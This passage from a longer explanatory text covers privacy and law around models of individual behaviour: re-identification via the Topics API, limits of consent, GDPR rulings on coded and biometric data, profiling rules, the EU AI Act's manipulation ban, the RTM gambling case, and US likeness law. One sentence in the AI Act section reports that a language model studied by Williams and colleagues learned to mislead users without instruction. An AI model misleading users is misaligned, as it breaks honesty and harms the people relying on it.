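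*On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack* (Jha, Leonardi and colleagues, 2023) simulated two websites that collect these topics for many weeks and then try to match their visitors. The sites can filter out most random topics by keeping only topics that appear at least twice. Real interests keep returning, but the chance that the browser randomly picks a particular topic twice in 30 weeks is less than 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 users, the sites correctly matched 15% to 17% and wrongly matched fewer than 0.2%.

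The restriction therefore protected most people in a simulation that used only topics. But a site could narrow the search with other clues, such as a visitor's internet address or time zone. The filter also removes genuine interests that a person rarely pursues, which makes some people harder to distinguish.

*openPDS* proposes keeping each person's data in a personal store that they control, and giving apps answers to questions instead of the raw data. But answers that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined. Each store also holds only one person's data, which makes it hard to check whether an answer is common or would single that person out.

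Restrictions on outsiders do not limit the company that holds the records. Withholding a trained model also does not stop others from building their own if the data is public, as August did with the chess system.

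## Consent and the law when a person is modelled

Technical protections do little against a company that already holds someone's records, so people also need rules about how the company may use those records. The most familiar rule is that the company must get the person's consent first. But consent means little unless people know roughly what they are agreeing to, and behavior models make that hard to know.

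### Why people can't fully agree in advance

People cannot foresee what a record of their choices reveals. Someone who lets a website record which bands they like has no reason to think they are disclosing their sexuality, but Kosinski's model of Facebook likes could often infer it from such indirect clues. The company running the website may be unable to warn them, because it often doesn't learn what the data can predict until it has trained a model.

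Later models can also extract more from a person's records than was possible when the person consented. According to Tournier and de Montjoye, identifying people in coded behavioral records once seemed so impractical that some people questioned whether privacy law should cover such records. Their profile-matching method made identification easier, even in records that companies had already shared.

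Refusing may not help much either, because a model trained on volunteers also works on people who refused. The 2022 chess network identified players who were not in its training data as accurately as players who were. In 2014, the scholars Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum called this the "tyranny of the minority", because the few people who share their data determine what companies can infer about everyone else.

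A model needs some data about a person who refuses to share their records, but the refusal itself can provide it. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to drivers who let it track them. Half of drivers are careful and half are risky, and 80% of the careful ones accept, compared with 20% of the risky ones. Of every 100 drivers, 50 refuse, and 40 of those are risky. The insurer can then charge everyone who refused a higher price, including the ten careful drivers who only wanted privacy.

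### Narrower consent and limits on use

One approach is to ask for consent separately for each purpose. A chess site could ask a player whether it may analyze their games to suggest exercises, then ask separately whether it may sell a model of the player to opponents. The player can judge these uses without understanding how the model works. The site has to ask again before any new use.

This deals fairly well with unexpected uses, but it multiplies requests, and people who see too many stop reading them. The European Commission gives "consent fatigue" as a reason for changing the EU's rules on cookies, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Consent could also expire, so that a company has to ask again as its methods improve. That works only while the company still controls the data, since nobody can recall a dataset that thousands of people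 have downloaded.

Another reply is to forbid some uses even when the person agrees. A rule against using shopping records to set health insurance prices, for example, would also protect people who refused to share their data and people who clicked "accept" without reading. The usual objection is that such rules stop adults from making choices they may have good reasons to make. Users of one sec, the app that interrupts people before they open distracting apps, want software to monitor and steer them. A ban on all steering would prevent them from using it, so a limit has to target harmful uses.

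Asking for consent for each purpose suits services that people choose for themselves. It can't protect people who refuse from inferences about them, because a model can make those inferences using the records of people who agreed. Limits on use protect them better.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, so refusing consent does not always prevent modelling.

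### When coded records count as personal data

The GDPR applies only to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Companies often replace names with codes before sharing records, and keep the key that links the two. In *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU had to decide whether such records are still personal data once someone else receives them.

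The case began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. An EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments, and sent some of the comments, labelled with code numbers, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* explains that Deloitte could not see the data people gave when they registered, and did not know whether one person or several had made a given comment. Some of the people affected complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data.

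The Court of Justice of the EU held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the code effectively prevents that recipient from identifying people. The Single Resolution Board, which had sent coded comments to Deloitte, could identify the commenters when it collected their comments. It therefore had to tell them about recipients of their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court also held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. It sent the case back to the lower court for a new decision.

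The ruling interprets a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data the same way as the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applies the ruling to the GDPR in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. It adopted the draft in July 2026 and took comments until October 30.

Under the draft, someone is identifiable if an organization could distinguish them from others and treat them differently, by means it is reasonably likely to use. The organization doesn't need to know their name. An advertiser that recognizes a returning visitor and shows them different offers could therefore be handling personal data.

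In a draft, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) proposes three tests for whether data are anonymous. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer something about them from it. Data that pass all three are safely anonymous, but data that fail any of them need further analysis. The EDPB also warns that detailed records of individuals are generally the easiest to re-identify.

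The same records can be personal data for one organization but not for another. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, and the records are personal for the institute only if it can identify the patients. In another, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyzes them on its behalf. The records are personal for both, because the agency acts for a retailer that can identify the customers.

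Decision traces will often have difficulty passing these tests. If a chess server gave researchers 100 coded games per player, the researchers could match them with games the same people had published under their usernames. Coded grocery records are harder to match because the recipient would need named shopping records for comparison. The coded records might therefore be anonymous when held by a university that has no named records, but not when held by a supermarket with a loyalty program.

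Under the GDPR, assessing whether someone is reasonably likely to identify a person from data means considering the cost, the time and the available technology. Lermen and colleagues' searches for the people behind forum profiles cost $1 to $4 each. A dataset that was anonymous five years ago may no longer be, so the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, in *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), recommends reassessing such data periodically.

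### The dispute over the definition of personal data

In November 2025, the Commission proposed adding a version of this test to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes. Information would be personal for a company only if that company could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for the company just because a later recipient could identify the person. According to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, the Commission said the change took the Court's case law into account.

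In a joint statement, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, which they said departed from the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. (The EDPS is the regulator for EU institutions.) Later recipients are important to the dispute because a data broker that could not identify anyone might argue that the GDPR did not apply to its files, even if it planned to sell them to a company that could.

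Supporters of the change think the current definition of personal data covers too much. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, argues that regulators have turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". The concern is reasonable for a small firm that receives coded data it can't link to anyone, although such a firm can already use the SRB ruling to argue that the data isn't personal data in its hands.

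The proposal has lost most of its political support. Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading the European Parliament's work on the package, opposes changing the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). The member states agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). According to White, it keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data. Negotiations on a final text cannot start until Parliament has agreed on its own position, so the existing definition still applies.

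### When behavior counts as biometric data

The GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data. It defines this as personal data produced by specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics, which allows or confirms their unique identification. A company that processes such data to identify someone needs that person's explicit consent or must qualify for another of a short list of exceptions.

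A raw log of keystroke times is probably not biometric data under this definition, but a vector that a company calculates from the log to recognize the typist probably is. EU regulators already listed typing and walking patterns among biometric techniques in 2012. The same reasoning should apply to vectors calculated from head and hand motion in virtual reality.

It is less clear whether a chess style vector counts as biometric data under the GDPR. The vector results from technical processing of behavior and can pick out one player among tens of thousands, so it fits the wording of the definition. But the GDPR's own examples are facial images and fingerprints, and a reading that covers chess moves might also cover shopping baskets. No EU court appears to have decided the question.

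The extra protection also depends on the purpose. It would not apply if a chess site used the vector only to suggest exercises, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still would. Using the vector to find banned players on new accounts would be identification. Consent is a poor basis for that use, because a banned player would refuse, and an honest player who has to agree before playing may not be agreeing freely.

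Inferences can also receive extra protection. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's special rules for sensitive data cover information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case involving Meta, it added that the rules apply whether or not the information is correct. A company that predicts from someone's likes that they are gay therefore can't avoid the rules by arguing that the prediction may be wrong.

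### Profiling and automated decisions

The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their behavior, preferences or movements. A model of a known customer's behavior fits this definition. A company may profile people if it has a legal ground to do so, but anyone can object, without giving a reason, to being profiled for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

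Stricter rules apply when a company makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects entirely by machine, such as refusing someone a loan. The company may do this only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask a human to review the decision.

A company might try to avoid these rules by selling predictions and leaving the decision to its customers. The Court of Justice largely ruled this out in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score.

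People can also ask how such a decision was made. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet, the Court held that a company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it applied, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. A list of the 256 numbers in a style vector would fail for the same reason. It would be more useful to explain how different behavior would have changed the result.

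Most targeted advertising falls outside the rules on automated decisions because its effects are too small. Under 2018 guidance from EU regulators, the rules can still apply in some cases, such as when a company repeatedly advertises high-interest loans to someone in financial trouble, or sets a personal price so high that the person can't afford to buy. The Commission's 2025 package would also have changed the rules on automated decisions, but the Council's first draft dropped those changes, according to the digital-rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

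### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban has no general exception for people who consent. It applies only if several conditions are all met, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The table applies the 2024 Act's conditions to an imagined gambling company and to the square task from Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, ignoring the Act's research exemption for the task.

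| Condition | Steering people between two squares | Timing bonuses to keep a problem gambler playing |
|---|---|---|
| The technique is subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Probably, because the program hides rewards | Depends on what the company conceals |
| It appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | Probably | Possibly |
| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Often | Requires evidence about what they would have done |
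| Significant harm is reasonably likely | No, people lost about three cents | Yes, if the likely losses are large |

The law can apply even when nobody intends to deceive, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). This matters for systems like Williams and colleagues' language model, which learned to mislead users without being instructed to.

It's hard to show what someone would otherwise have done, but a company's own model could provide evidence. Suppose a customer's predicted chance of depositing money was 10% without a bonus and 40% with one. If the model was right and the bonus didn't put anyone off depositing, three-quarters of similar customers who deposited after receiving the bonus would not have deposited without it.

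A related ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities caused by age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only if the AI distorts behavior and is likely to cause significant harm, but the AI need not use a manipulative technique. The law firm Wiggin cites the example, from the Commission's guidance, of a game that analyzes children's behavior and gives them personalized, unpredictable rewards to keep them playing. This is similar to what the adversary did in the square task, except that the task involved adults and a few cents rather than children and compulsive play.

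Companies that break the AI Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading of the bans. Under the guidelines, chatbot providers should also build in reasonable safeguards against harmful manipulation. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to a national authority.

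The thresholds make the ban poorly suited to small effects on many people. The small gain from personalization that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would hardly count as appreciably impairing anyone's judgment, even if it could matter in a close election. In June 2026, the Council gave final approval to amendments meant to streamline the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

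### A problem gambler's consent

The English case *RTM v Bonne Terre* tested whether consent protects someone whose judgment is impaired. RTM, whose name the courts have kept secret, gambled with Sky Betting and Gaming. The company placed cookies on his devices, processed his data and sent him targeted marketing. His lawyer said he had lost more than £45,000 over almost ten years, according to Insurance Journal's *Sky Betting Illegally Collected Gambler's Data, Court Rules* (2025). RTM argued that he had not validly consented to the marketing, and that it had made him gamble and lose more than he would have without it.

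In January 2025, the High Court ruled in his favor. The judge accepted that the man had taken deliberate steps that indicated consent, but found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. His consent was not good enough, so the company's activities were unlawful.

The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in April 2026. According to the court's summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something that signaled agreement, and that the signal was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what the person was thinking, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant. 11KBW (2026), the chambers of five barristers in the case, adds that courts must still consider what the company told the person and the structural relationship between them.

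The Court of Appeal relied partly on the need for certainty, because a website with millions of users cannot examine each person's state of mind when they click a button. But a gambling company may have a model that flags likely problem gamblers, so it could know that some customers are vulnerable. The court held that even this knowledge does not affect whether the customer consented.

The court also found that the trial judge was wrong to treat the profiling as necessarily unlawful, and was not entitled to find that the company used cookies to personalize its marketing to RTM. It sent the case back to the High Court. No court has yet decided whether the marketing made him gamble more, so the case provides no evidence about how well such targeting works.

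RTM has appealed again, and the UK Supreme Court granted permission in part on September 28, 2026 (*Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)*, 2026). The court's record lists the meaning of consent as one of three issues but does not specify which ones the permission covers. For now, consent law in England offers little extra protection to people with an addiction, and the AI Act does not apply there. Any further protection has to come from limits on what companies may do, such as gambling regulation.

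### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so most of the relevant rules come from the states. State laws usually let a company model people until they object, although many require consent for sensitive data.

California's privacy law treats inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile of someone's preferences, behavior, abilities or psychological tendencies. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that companies must disclose these inferences on request, including those they generated themselves. The right to deletion covers only information that a company collected from the person, so someone may be able to see a prediction about themselves but not have it deleted.

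State laws also differ on which behavior counts as biometric. California's definition includes typing and walking patterns that contain identifying information. Illinois has a stricter law that lets people sue companies directly, but it covers only eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the hand or face. A company that identifies people by their typing would therefore be subject to California's biometric rules but not to the Illinois law.

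Most of the roughly 20 states with general privacy laws let people opt out of profiling for important decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs. Since July 2025, people in Minnesota have also been able to ask why profiling led to a decision and what they could have done to get a different one.

California's regulations on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but companies that already use such systems have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the main requirements. They must tell people about the system in advance, explain its decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The rules cover decisions about finance, housing, education, employment and health care, but not advertising, and apply only when a machine replaces or substantially replaces human judgment.

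A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires many businesses to disclose, next to a price, that they set it using an algorithm and the customer's personal data. Customers can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more or less than others. The notice also doesn't mean that the price is bad, since most customers would have paid less under the personalized prices that Dubé and Misra studied.

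### Rights over a model of oneself

A model that acts like a particular person raises questions that ordinary profiling does not. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine an online course that models each of its teaching assistants so that students can choose the one whose style they prefer. The assistants might expect to be asked for permission and paid. If a model was rude to students, people might blame the real assistant, who had no control over what it wrote. The paper raises a similar concern about simulated matches between champions of different eras, where a model's loss could affect the real player's reputation.

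Under the GDPR, a style vector linked to someone's account is personal data, so that person can ask for a copy and sometimes have it erased. Rights over a shared network that learned from thousands of people are harder to claim. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that whether such a model contains personal data depends on how likely someone is to extract that data from it. The GDPR doesn't protect the dead, including many of the 20th-century champions that Sogliuzzo and colleagues modelled. It also doesn't cover purely private projects, such as modelling a friend to practice against at home.

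American regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' photos after misleading users about the technology. This remedy is available only when a company has broken the law, and it does not give people a general right to have models of them deleted.

Likeness laws protect a person's identity from unauthorized commercial use. California's statute covers a person's name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness. Newer state laws on digital replicas mostly cover realistic copies of a voice or appearance. A person's way of choosing chess moves does not fit naturally into any of these categories.

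Courts have sometimes read "likeness" more broadly. Electronic Arts sold college football video games whose unnamed players had the same jersey numbers, builds, home states and skills as real athletes. In 2013, a federal appeals court let the athletes' claims proceed, rejecting the company's argument that free speech protected the games. But the characters also looked like the athletes, so the case doesn't establish that copying someone's playing style is enough to count as using their likeness. In 2007, another appeals court allowed a fantasy baseball company to use players' names and statistics without a license.

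Copyright protects particular works, not a person's style or the facts of what they did. A company that sells a chess program under a grandmaster's name would still be wise to get permission. Magnus Carlsen's own company released such a program, Play Magnus, in 2014. If a company sold the same model without his name or face, he would have a much weaker claim under likeness law. A rival who trained one privately to prepare for a match probably wouldn't violate that law.
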